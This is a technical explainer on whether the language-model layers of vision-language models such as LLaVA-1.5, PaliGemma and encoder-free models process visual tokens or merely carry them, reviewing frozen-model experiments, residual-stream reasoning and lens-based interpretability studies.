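# Do language models compute on visual tokens or only carry them? The experiments and how to test it

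## How a language model takes in an image, and what the two accounts claim

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Most open ones have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors. The connector, a small trained network, maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the mapped vectors are called visual tokens. The language model, which was trained on text before images, takes the visual tokens and the word vectors in one input sequence and produces the answer. Each of its layers processes visual tokens with the same weights it uses for words.

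Researchers disagree about whether processing the visual tokens in the language model's layers contributes to the answer. On the carrying account, the layers leave the tokens' content essentially as the encoder and connector produced it, until the text positions use it. On the computing account, the layers add image-specific information to the visual tokens, and the model's answers depend on that information. An image often adds hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, each of which goes through every layer, and much of that computation may be unnecessary if the carrying account is right. The question also matters for diagnosing errors. When a model miscounts chairs, the fault may lie in what the visual tokens contain or in how the text positions use it.

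### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, described by Liu, Li and colleagues in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is one of the simplest models of this design. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel patches. This makes 24 rows of 24 patches, and *Imp* (2024) reports 576 feature vectors per image for LLaVA-1.5. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and in each layer every patch can attend to every other. The vector for a patch of fur therefore already reflects the dog around it when the language model receives the vector.

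The connector in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer perceptron. It maps each of the 576 vectors to the width of a word embedding, and the results go into Vicuna, a language model whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. Each patch becomes one visual token at one position in the sequence.

Connectors seem to do little beyond this translation. The first LLaVA had a single linear layer, and changing to two layers raised the 7B model's score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, from 46.8 to 47.3. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, found no gain from adding a hidden layer to a linear connector. The average score was 77.2 without the hidden layer and 77.1 with it. The number of visual tokens varies more. PaliGemma uses 256, 1,024 or 4,096, depending on the image's resolution. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient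 Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's newer Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches in blocks of 16 to produce 256 visual tokens. Some fine detail is therefore lost before the language model starts.

Training has two stages. For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage trained the connector on 558,000 image-text pairs, and the second trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Vicuna's layers could therefore adapt to images. But the training loss in such models usually counts only the words of the caption or answer. It doesn't score predictions of the next visual token, so training can shape how the layers process visual tokens only through the later text tokens that attend to them.

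### Captions from frozen language models

The question of what the layers contribute goes back to experiments with frozen language models, whose weights stay fixed while a component that feeds them is trained. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) froze a text model of 7 billion parameters and trained an image encoder from scratch by passing gradients back through the frozen model. They used about three million captioned images, and the encoder turned each image into only two visual tokens. The system learned to caption images. Without any training on questions, it also correctly answered 29.5% of VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, while a version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2%. This small gap widened to 38.2% against 33.3% with four worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning the language model as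 well lowered the score without examples to 24.0%.

The whole encoder was trained in that experiment, so it could have learned to produce whatever vectors the language model handles best. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) ruled this out in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They froze both the encoder and the text model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and trained only one linear layer between them. With CLIP as the encoder, the system scored 54.9 on the COCO image collection by CIDEr-D, which measures how well a caption's words match human captions. Their own run of MAGMA, a system that also tunes the networks on either side, scored 47.5. With BEIT, an encoder trained on images without any text, the score was 22.3, and with randomly initialised encoders it was about 5.

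Caption quality depended on what the encoder had learned. When the same group used a BEIT further trained to classify images, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0, so GPT-J's layers had evidently not made up for categories that plain BEIT failed to separate. Results on question answering were weaker throughout. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 37.0% without an image, while the CLIP version scored 40.3% and the BEIT version only 31.7%.

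*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer components, joining three frozen language models to three frozen encoders through a three-layer connector. A GPT-4o-based judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for those from Qwen2-VL-7B, an Alibaba model whose language model was trained on images.

A language model trained only on text can describe an image, and there are two possible explanations. The connector may deliver vectors so close to the language model's own representations of concepts that text positions can read them directly. Or the layers may have learned operations from text that also work on image features. An early finding pointed to the second explanation. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) recounts that Schwettmann and colleagues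 also fed image features to a frozen text model through a linear map, and found that the translation into words happened in deeper layers, not at the input. They traced it to particular neurons that had a causal effect on the captions.

### What a layer does to a visual token

A transformer layer adds to a vector and never overwrites it. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. Write x for that vector as it enters a layer. The layer then makes two additions:

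x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + feed-forward output, computed from x′

The result, x″, enters the next layer, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The model therefore needs no special mechanism to carry a visual token, which happens when the layers' additions are small or irrelevant.

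The feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Attention is the only path between positions. Each attention head has weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and from the vector xⱼ at position j (after a normalisation step, left out here) it computes a key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. A text position t computes a query qₜ = W_Q xₜ and reads as follows:

score of j = qₜ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key

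weight aₜⱼ = softmax of the scores over all positions that t may attend to

attention output at t = W_O Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, summed over the heads

When position j holds a visual token, kⱼ is an image key and vⱼ an image value. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the attending position receives. In LLaVA-1.5, text tokens can access the image only through these keys and values, and each head in each layer has 576 of each.

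A change to a visual token can therefore reach the answer only through the keys and values of later layers. Nothing uses the last layer's output at image positions, so at most 31 of Vicuna's 32 layers can affect the answer by changing visual tokens.

### Why the question usually cannot reach the image

Language models generate text from left to right, and the causal mask enforces that order by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model adds minus infinity to the attention scores of later positions, which makes their softmax weights zero.

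Most models place the image before the question. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that the text therefore cannot affect the image keys and values, so the model can compute them once and store them. At every layer, LLaVA-1.5 produces the same 576 vectors for a picture whether the user asks for the colour of a cup or the number of chairs. Any work the layers do on visual tokens in such a model must be general-purpose, much like that of extra encoder layers, and anything tailored to the question happens at text positions.

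Within the image, the mask also prevents each visual token from attending to later ones. The tokens enter row by row, so the top-left one cannot attend to any other patch, while the bottom-right one can attend to all of them. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) argues that this conflicts with the encoder, where patches can attend to each other in both directions.

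Text can still influence the image tokens if it comes before the image. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that a suitable text prefix improved the visual representations on three perception tasks. PaliGemma removes the causal mask from both the image and the prompt, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task, and keeps it only for the answer. To test this choice, Beyer and colleagues retrained the model with a causal mask on the prompt, and again with the mask extended to the image. Both versions worked, but clearly worse than the original. In both, the words of the prompt also could not attend to later words, which could explain the drop, so the result does not prove that visual tokens use the question.

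### Four claims of increasing strength

"The layers process visual tokens" can mean several things, and papers on both sides switch between these meanings. Sorting the claims by what a layer adds to a visual token helps keep them distinct.

| Claim | What the layer adds | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Next to nothing | Later layers can use the connector's original vectors, and the answers stay the same |
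| Common shift | The same vector for every image | Tokens drift away from their input, yet the average addition over many images can stand in for the real one |
| Private change | Something that depends on that token alone, through the feed-forward block | The average addition no longer suffices, but blocking attention between visual tokens does no harm |
| Exchange | Something that depends on other visual tokens, through attention | Blocking attention between visual tokens damages answers, most of all about relations between parts of the image |

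No change and common shift are versions of the carrying account. Private change and exchange belong to the computing account if the answers depend on what the layers add. Different layers of one model may well fit different claims. Common shift is the easiest to overlook. When a layer adds only a common shift, skipping it can ruin the answers just because later layers were trained with the shift in place, and this damage looks like evidence of computing.

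A private change is a function of one vector, so it cannot add information about the image to that vector. It can put the existing information into a form that later layers can use. Suppose a text position has to find the patches that have exactly one of two features. Attention scores are linear in the token's (normalised) vector, and no linear score ranks "one feature" above both "neither" and "both". A feed-forward block at the image position can compute whether exactly one feature is present and write the result as a separate direction. Exchange can also add information to a position, because it brings in content that only other positions held.

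Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) make the no-change claim in a results heading of *Process then Retrieve*, "Vision representations don't change across layers". They ran 100 captioned images through PaliGemma-3B and measured the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between each layer's visual tokens and the next layer's. It stayed high through the first ten layers and then fell to about 0.91. The heading claims more than this measurement supports, because neighbouring layers can be similar even when the tokens change a lot over many layers. If each step had a similarity of 0.95 and turned in a new direction, the similarity to the starting vector after 17 steps would be only 0.42.

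Krojer and colleagues instead compared each layer with the input. In their frozen language models, visual tokens often kept a similarity above 0.8 through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the similarity of visual tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10. The claim that visual tokens don't change is therefore false in general, though it is nearly true for language models that never trained on images. Training alone may not explain the difference, because Qwen2-VL also differs from those models in several other ways. The fall to 0.10 doesn't establish the computing account either, because a shift shared by all the visual tokens would also produce it.

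Even the high similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because part of the apparent stability of visual tokens may come from their length. Krojer and colleagues also report that visual tokens are longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. Adding a vector of length 10 can turn a vector of length 1,000 by at most 0.6 degrees, but it can turn one of length 20 by up to 30 degrees. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) tracks summary measures such as matrix entropy, which describes how evenly the tokens spread over the available directions, and finds that these measures settle early for image tokens but keep changing for text. Stable entropy doesn't show that the tokens themselves are stable, though, because a layer could rotate all of them together without changing it.

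Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing common shift directly in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models*. They recorded the mean output of every linear projection at image positions over 100 training examples, then replaced the real outputs with these means, working inwards from the first layer and, separately, from the last. Accuracy often held up across many early or late layers but dropped sharply once the replacement reached the middle, roughly layers 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This pattern fits a common shift at both ends and real computation in between, but the replaced projections include those that make image keys and values, so text tokens in a patched layer read the same average from every image. The drop in the middle may come from this disrupted reading rather than from missing updates to the visual tokens. The early layers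 give clearer evidence, because accuracy on these tasks mostly survived there without any image-specific update.

The size of the updates to visual tokens is a poor guide to how much the tokens change privately and how much they exchange information. Shanbhag and colleagues found that attention supplies 40 to 60% of the update in most layers of PaliGemma. This doesn't prove exchange, because an attention head can attend mainly to the token's own position or add nearly the same vector for every image. In the final layer, the feed-forward block's share jumps above 80% and the length of its contribution rises from about 100 to 400, but the model doesn't use that layer's output at image positions. Liu, Kamath and colleagues favor the computing account on other grounds. They probed image values for what they encode and concluded that the language model refines the visual information it receives.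 Other groups have built text-trained layers into pure vision networks to test whether such layers are useful for processing image features at all.

### A toy example with two patches

Suppose an image has only two patches, and each visual token is a pair of numbers giving the patch's brightness and its side (1 for left, −1 for right). The left token is (3, 1) and the right token is (5, −1). No layer changes either token, and the model must say which patch is brighter.

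Each layer has its own key and value matrices. Say that in layer 1 the key is the second number and the value is the first, and that layer 2 uses the same numbers with the sign flipped:

| | Left token (3, 1) | Right token (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Key in layer 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Value in layer 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Key in layer 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Value in layer 2 | −3 | −5 |

The visual tokens' vectors are frozen, but each layer computes different keys and values from them. The text tokens therefore don't necessarily get the same information from the image at every layer.

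Suppose the text position sends the query 4 in both layers, and its attention to itself is ignored. In layer 1 the scores are 4 for the left token and −4 for the right. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the text position reads 0.9997 × 3 + 0.0003 × 5, or 3.00, and adds it to an empty slot in its own residual stream. In layer 2 the scores swap, nearly all the weight goes to the right token, and the text position reads −5.00. The slot now holds 3.00 − 5.00 = −2.00. A negative number means the right patch is brighter. If the question were instead whether the patches differ, a feed-forward block at the text position could take the absolute value, which is 2 here and would be 0 for equal patches.

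Under the carrying account, a model can compare two parts of an image without either part's visual token ever holding the comparison. The account is therefore compatible with visual reasoning, as long as the reasoning takes place at text positions.

A second model could answer the same question by exchange. In this model, each visual token has a third number that starts at 0. In layer 1, one head lets the right token attend to the left one and adds −3 to the right token's third number, while another head adds 5 from the right token itself. The right token is now (5, −1, 2), and in layer 2 the text only needs to read the 2. (The left token could not have done this under a causal mask, because the right one comes after it.) Both models answer "right", but an experimenter can tell them apart by resetting the right token to (5, −1, 0) before layer 2. The reset doesn't affect the first model,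 but it erases the result that the text reads in the second.

The first model's method needs much more computation as the number of patches grows. LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens form 165,600 pairs, and a text position can read with only a fixed number of attention heads in each layer. If the layers do compute on visual tokens, the evidence should be clearest on tasks that depend on many small relations between patches, such as tracing the outline of one object among several.

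## Language-model layers used as vision layers

Layers trained on text might be able to process image vectors even if they don't do so in a normal vision-language model, so this ability needs a separate test. Captioning with a frozen language model can't isolate it, because all the useful computation could happen at the text positions. Several groups therefore put language-model layers into networks that classify images without any text, and compared them with random layers and with layers trained on images.

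### A frozen GPT-2 that classifies images

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) froze the attention and feed-forward weights in every layer of GPT-2, a text model. It trained only a linear input layer, a linear output layer, the position embeddings, and the scale and bias of the layer norms. Together these made up about 0.09% of the parameters in the 12-layer version. Images entered as sequences of 4-by-4-pixel patches, and the output layer predicted the class from the last patch's final vector. The input and output layers handled one position at a time, so information could pass between patches only through attention heads trained on text.

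Three of the seven tasks used images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) and a harder version of CIFAR-10 that feeds in each image as 1,024 grey pixels, one per position. The others were two bit-string puzzles, nested list operations and protein classification. The frozen model solved both puzzles perfectly and scored 38.4% on the list operations and 12.7% on proteins, compared with 38% and 9% for fully trained transformers. On the image tasks it scored 98.0%, 72.1% and 38.6%, compared with 99.1%, 70.3% and 42% for full training. Lu and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models learn computation that works on any type of data. The CIFAR-10 comparison favored the frozen model, though, because it had 36 layers and the fully trained one had 3. With 12 layers, the frozen model scored 68.2%.

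Much of that score did not depend on text training. A 12-layer GPT-2 with frozen random weights reached 61.7%, so text training added 6.5 points. Better-scaled weights probably don't explain the difference, because random weights with the same mean and spread per layer as the text-trained ones scored only 56.5%. A frozen transformer trained on images reached 72.5%. These models were not completely frozen, because their layer norms were trained, and layer norms rescale every channel twice per layer. Training only the output layer gave 25%, and training the layer norms as well raised this to 54%.

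Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best rate for each model on separate validation data and averaged three runs. The fully trained models broke down just above 0.001, and any lower rate reversed the ranking on the single-pixel task. With the best rates, the accuracies on images were:

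| GPT-2 layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, text-trained weights | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from text-trained weights | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Contrary to the original claim, frozen layers did not match full training, trailing it by more than 11 points on CIFAR-10. But frozen layers trained on text still beat random frozen layers on every task. On the single-pixel task they led by 10.5 points, compared with 2.5 in the original experiment. Full training on that task also worked better when it started from text-trained layers rather than random ones, but this was not true on ordinary CIFAR-10.

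Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, found a similar benefit on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand classes. Starting from text-trained weights raised test accuracy from 66.5% to 68.8% for GPT-2 and from 64.0% to 67.7% for LLaMA 3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. On CIFAR-100 the LLaMA model gained 15.4 points. But when trained from scratch it had scored only 49.3% there, against 58.0% for the much smaller GPT-2, so the text-trained weights may mainly have made up for the model being too large for the dataset. Luo and Shen also used the same training settings for both starting points, which is risky given what Rothermel and colleagues found. They first trained the networks on images with random labels, to adapt the weights to image data, and at this stage freezing certain text-trained layers sometimes worked better than updating all of them.

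These results could arise without useful changes to most of the visual tokens. In the frozen GPT-2, the output layer takes only the last patch's vector as input, and the causal mask lets only the last patch attend to the whole image. The last patch can therefore gather information from the other positions, as the words of a question do in a vision-language model. The experiment shows that attention heads trained on text can usefully collect image information, which is also true on the carrying account.

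### One LLaMA block at the end of a vision network

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) inserted one transformer block from a text-trained language model, by default the last block of LLaMA-7B, between the final block of a vision transformer and the classifier. A trainable linear layer on each side of the inserted block converted between its width and the vision transformer's. They removed the block's causal mask and position encoding, froze its weights and trained the rest of the network from scratch on ImageNet.

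Adding the frozen block raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% for the smallest vision transformer, from 80.1% to 80.7% for the middle one and from 80.6% to 81.7% for the largest. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos chosen to fool classifiers, the largest gained 3.5 points. The block also improved results by about one point on action recognition in video and by 0.6 points on VQAv2. It made little difference to forecasting movement in traffic, where the error at the end of the predicted path fell from 1.10 to 1.08.

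The two linear layers add trainable parameters, which alone could explain the gain. To test this, Pang and colleagues replaced the LLaMA block with a simple nonlinearity and a normalisation step between the linear layers. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 80.4%, half the gain with the LLaMA block. Training the LLaMA block along with everything else led to overfitting and an accuracy of 78.9%. A randomly initialised block of the same size reached 76.9%, but they trained that block too, so its low score may only reflect the difficulty of training such a large block on ImageNet. A frozen random block would have better isolated the effect of text training, especially since frozen random layers did well in GPT-2.

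Other comparisons add a little evidence. Blocks from different depths of LLaMA-7B have the same shape but gave clearly different accuracies, so the particular weights matter. Blocks from OPT, another family of text models, improved accuracy only when they came from models with at least 1.3 billion parameters. Those from the 125- and 350-million-parameter models lowered it from about 75% to under 72%. But the blocks of larger models are also wider, and the two smallest needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

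Later work repeated the basic finding on other tasks. *LM4LV* (2024) found that one frozen layer of LLaMA-2-7B removed noise from images better than a small trained network did. Layer 8 worked best, and deeper layers did gradually worse. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) kept all of LLaMA-2-7B's layers frozen and trained a vision encoder from scratch on visual reasoning puzzles. The combination beat the same language model working from perfect descriptions of the images. But the encoder may have solved part of the puzzles itself, because it was trained on them. The captioning system of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues has the same weakness.

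Pang and colleagues attribute the gains to "information filtering", in which the frozen block picks out the informative visual tokens and amplifies their contribution. As evidence, they compared the patches with the strongest activations to outlines of the object in each photo. The overlap was generally better in networks trained with the LLaMA block than without it, and better than the overlap obtained from attention weights.

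But the ImageNet classifier uses only the class token, an extra position added to the patches. Since the LLaMA block comes last, nothing uses its output at the patch positions. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it with an equation in which the processed patches add up to the class token's vector. The equation is exact only if the block is linear, and transformer blocks are nonlinear. The block must therefore have helped through the class token, which attends to the patches through text-trained keys and values and then passes through the text-trained feed-forward part, or by changing what the vision layers before it learned. In this experiment, too, the block could have helped without its text-trained weights improving the visual tokens themselves.

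Some shorter training runs in the same paper come closer to testing updates to visual tokens. With the LLaMA block in the middle of the network, where later layers use its output at the patches, accuracy was 75.55%, compared with 75.32% for the plain network. The control with only the linear layers reached 75.5% at the end of the network, so this gain is no evidence that the text-trained weights help. At the start of the network, the block lowered accuracy to 72.66%. Two LLaMA blocks in a row at the end reached the highest accuracy, 77.10%, compared with 75.84% for one. The second block can use the first block's output at the patches, but the class token also passes through both blocks, and either could account for the extra 1.3 points.

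### Models without a vision encoder

Encoder-free vision-language models are a harder test of the language model's layers. They turn each patch of raw pixels into a visual token with a linear map or a very small network, and leave the rest of the visual processing to those layers. *Pixel-SAIL* (2025) describes the input vectors as poor in semantic information, and a linear map of one patch can hardly contain much. The model can recognise a dog only after the layers have combined information from many patches, either at the image positions or at text positions that attend to them.

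*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) gives an overview of how the designs differ. SOLO feeds the projected patches straight into one transformer. EVE also trains its visual features to match those of an existing encoder. EVEv2 and Mono-InternVL give images and text separate weights inside the transformer, so they provide less evidence about layers that process both. SAIL and NEO train a single transformer on pixels at large scale.

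In *The Scalability of Simplicity*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAIL from Mistral-7B, a text model. They trained it on 512 million image-text pairs, computing the loss only on the text, and let the patches of an image attend to each other in both directions. To find out what the image vectors contained, they froze the model and used its vectors to train an attention-based classifier for ImageNet and a segmentation network for ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with every region labelled. The segmentation score, mIoU, measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones.

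| Frozen model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | 42.0% | 27.1 |
| EVEv2 | 44.9% | 40.9 |
| SOLO | 59.1% | 35.1 |
| SAIL | 85.0% | 55.3 |
| InternViT (vision encoder, 6 billion parameters) | 88.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-22B (vision encoder, 22 billion parameters) | 89.5% | 55.3 |

SAIL's vectors are nearly as good as those of large dedicated encoders. Its segmentation score may partly come from ViT-Adapter, an add-on Lei and colleagues used that extracts some image features of its own. The ImageNet result doesn't have this problem. Results vary greatly among encoder-free models, and the amount of training probably accounts for much of the difference. The version of SAIL tested here had seen all 512 million pairs, while the other three saw between 33 and 92 million images in pretraining. Two-way attention between patches may have helped as well. In a 0.5-billion-parameter SAIL,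 switching to causal attention lowered the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos, from 20.1 to 16.2, though that version also used a simpler position encoding.

All of SAIL's weights changed during training on images, so its scores show what a language model's layers can learn to do with visual tokens, but not that learning from text prepared the layers for it.

Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, looked for the layers that do this work in Gemma 4 12B, a 48-layer encoder-free model from Google. Gemma places text before the image, so its image vectors could take up information from the text as early as the first layer. Harwath and colleagues gave the model 797 photos with no caption, the right caption or a wrong one, and compared the image vectors layer by layer. The vectors were almost the same across the three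 conditions up to layer 12 and then diverged quickly.

They then ran a causal test on 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. The picture, sound and question went through the early layers separately, and the model combined them only from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy stayed around its normal 40.4% when the model combined them by layer 12, and fell to the chance level of 25% when it did so much later. Because normal accuracy is only 15 points above chance, small losses would be hard to notice. The first quarter of the network therefore works much like a separate encoder, though not an especially good one by standard tests. Across ten classification and clustering tasks, the image vectors from layer 10 averaged 58.4, compared with 73.6 for the small version of SigLIP 2, a vision encoder from Google. The layer 10 vectors came close on satellite photos, with 83.2%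 against 86.4%, but reached only 53.7% on pet breeds, where SigLIP 2 scored 92.9%. Harwath and colleagues chose layer 10 because it did best on these same tasks, which favours Gemma slightly.

Ge and colleagues investigated what such layers have to learn when there is no encoder to supply it. They measured how well a model predicts text from the real image, from the same image with its patches shuffled, and from a plain grey image. The model's "layout information" is the loss that shuffling adds, which measures how much the arrangement of the patches helps it predict the text. They trained encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters from scratch on text and images. After 40 billion tokens, these models had only 0.04 to 0.07 nats (a unit of prediction loss) of layout information on scanned documents. Putting a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front of the 323-million-parameter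 model raised its layout information to 0.70 nats. With shuffled patches, the losses with and without the encoder were nearly equal on five of six image types, so almost all of the encoder's benefit came from arrangement, above all from reading text in images. An encoder of the same design that started from random weights brought no such gain in 8 billion tokens of training.

The large released models have caught up with recent encoder-based models. On the same documents, Ge and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.76 nats for NEO, Mono-InternVL and Gemma 4 12B, and between 0.65 and 0.82 for the encoder-based models. But the measure covers the whole model, so it does not show whether the layers relate patches to each other at image positions or at the text positions that attend to them.

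### The same layers with and without an encoder

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, made the most direct comparison. They trained pairs of models of up to 44 billion parameters with the same language-model layers, data and number of visual tokens, but gave only one model in each pair a SigLIP 2 encoder. Without the encoder, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their input vectors fell much earlier in the network. For text tokens, it changed in nearly the same way in both models. The same kind of layer therefore changes visual tokens heavily when they arrive as raw patches, and less at first when an encoder has already processed them. Attention may explain part of the difference, because only the encoder-free models let patches attend to each other in both directions.

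Training offers a plausible reason, because the layers learn to improve visual tokens only to the extent that text positions attend to them. In an encoder-free model with 8 billion parameters, text positions at layer 12 at first gave 22% of their attention to the image, which rose to 65% around when the loss suddenly dropped. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model first had to make its visual tokens useful enough to attract attention. With a pretrained encoder, text positions attended strongly to the image from early on. Such a model can lower its loss just by using the encoder's output, so processing the visual tokens further improves it less.

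A language model's layers can thus learn to do most of what an encoder does. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that encoder-free models will match encoder-based ones at around 10²² training operations, well below what today's largest models use. But most of the models in this debate have an encoder. Their language-model layers may leave this ability largely unused, or they may do something the encoder did not, such as relating distant parts of a scene.

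There seems to be room for more visual processing after the encoder. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) modified LLaVA so that visual tokens had their own query, key and value matrices and could attend to each other in both directions. They also fed in both global and local image features. On many benchmarks, the modified models beat ordinary LLaVA models, including some with twice as many parameters. The standard layers evidently don't do all the processing that could improve the answer, but the result doesn't show how much they already do. It also doesn't prove that better visual tokens caused the improvement, because new key and value matrices change what the text positions read even from the same tokens.

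## Translating visual tokens into words, layer by layer

Researchers also study ordinary vision-language models by translating their visual tokens into words at every layer, with methods called lenses. If a token from a photo of a dog translates to nonsense at the input and to "dog" at layer 25, the recognition seems to have happened inside the language model. If it translates to "dog" from the start, the recognition seems to have happened earlier, in the encoder and connector. Researchers have drawn both conclusions, even about the same model, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of lens.

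### Three lenses

Krojer and colleagues point out that the three main lenses follow the same procedure. Each lens takes a visual token's vector at some layer and scores it against every vector in a large reference set, where each vector has a word attached. It then returns the words for the few highest-scoring reference vectors, often five. The lenses differ in where the reference vectors come from.

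The embedding lens uses cosine similarity to compare visual tokens with the vectors in the input embedding matrix, which holds each vocabulary entry's vector before the first layer. This comparison seems natural at the input, because the connector puts visual tokens where word embeddings normally go.

A language model multiplies the last layer's vector by its output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible next word. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer. In effect, it returns the word that the model would predict next if that layer were its last.

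Krojer and colleagues introduced LatentLens, which interprets visual tokens using the vectors of words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photos, through the language model and stored the vectors at eight layers, with up to 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. LatentLens compares a visual token with every stored vector by cosine similarity, whichever layer the vector comes from. A token from a clock tower might match the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", and the user gets the whole phrase as well as the word.

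Context matters because it changes a word's vector inside the network. At the input, "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, but a few layers later it differs between a river bank and a savings bank. The embedding lens has one reference vector for both meanings, while LatentLens can have one for each. The logit lens can miss what is there for a different reason, because it returns what might come next. For an image patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

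### Object words in LLaVA's later layers

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5. In 170 COCO photos, each with a fairly large object, it measured how many of the object's patches translated to the object's name. On average, 23.7% did in the best layer for each photo. That layer was 25.7 on average, out of 33 (apparently the model's 32 layers plus the input). In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%, with the average peak at layer 25.1 of 29.

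Even at the peak, three quarters of the object patches in LLaVA-1.5 did not translate to the object's name. The count is strict because it accepts only the name of the object's category. Patches from a sweater sometimes translated to "diam" and "cross", which fit its pattern, and others in a photo of a switch translated to the Chinese or Korean for "year" and "month". But choosing the best layer separately for each photo inflates the average, because it picks up chance peaks. The timing also depends on the lens. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that with the embedding lens, the share of object tokens that translate to their object's name rises from about 2% at the input to about 10% after layer 7.

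Neo and colleagues were surprised that the logit lens works on visual tokens at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. They concluded that the layers refine visual tokens towards words. A simpler explanation may be that the layers, which were trained on text to turn vectors into next-word predictions, push visual tokens the same way even if nothing in the model uses the result.

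### Removing the object's tokens

In a separate experiment, Neo and colleagues tested whether the information about an object is located at the object's position. Before the first layer of the language model, they replaced chosen visual tokens with an average visual token computed from 50,000 ImageNet photos. They used COCO photos with a small object that appeared only once. They kept only photos in which LLaVA-1.5 recognised the object normally but not after they had covered it with noise, so that the model couldn't guess it from the scene.

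The model then had to describe the image, say whether the object was in it, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
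| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest attribution | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Replacing only the object's own tokens makes at most a third of the answers fail. The accuracy drop of over 70% reported in the abstract holds for descriptions and open questions when the nearest neighbouring tokens are replaced too.

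In the random baseline, replacing tokens with average vectors did little damage, so inserting such vectors is not very harmful in itself. Replacing the unusually long vectors that vision encoders often produce in background patches also had little effect, so the model hardly relies on any summary of the whole image they may store. The tokens with the highest attribution are those that integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, rated most important for the answer "Yes". Replacing 40 of them did less damage than replacing about 33 tokens in and around the object.

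The LLaVA-1.5 figures for descriptions and yes/no questions probably come from about 40 photos, because every percentage matches a whole number of photos out of 39 or 41. The filtered set had 4,318. A related model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, and its figures suggest a much larger sample for these two tests. Replacing the object's tokens and one ring of neighbouring tokens made 83% of its descriptions and 86% of its yes/no answers fail, compared with 9% and 0% for 40 random tokens.

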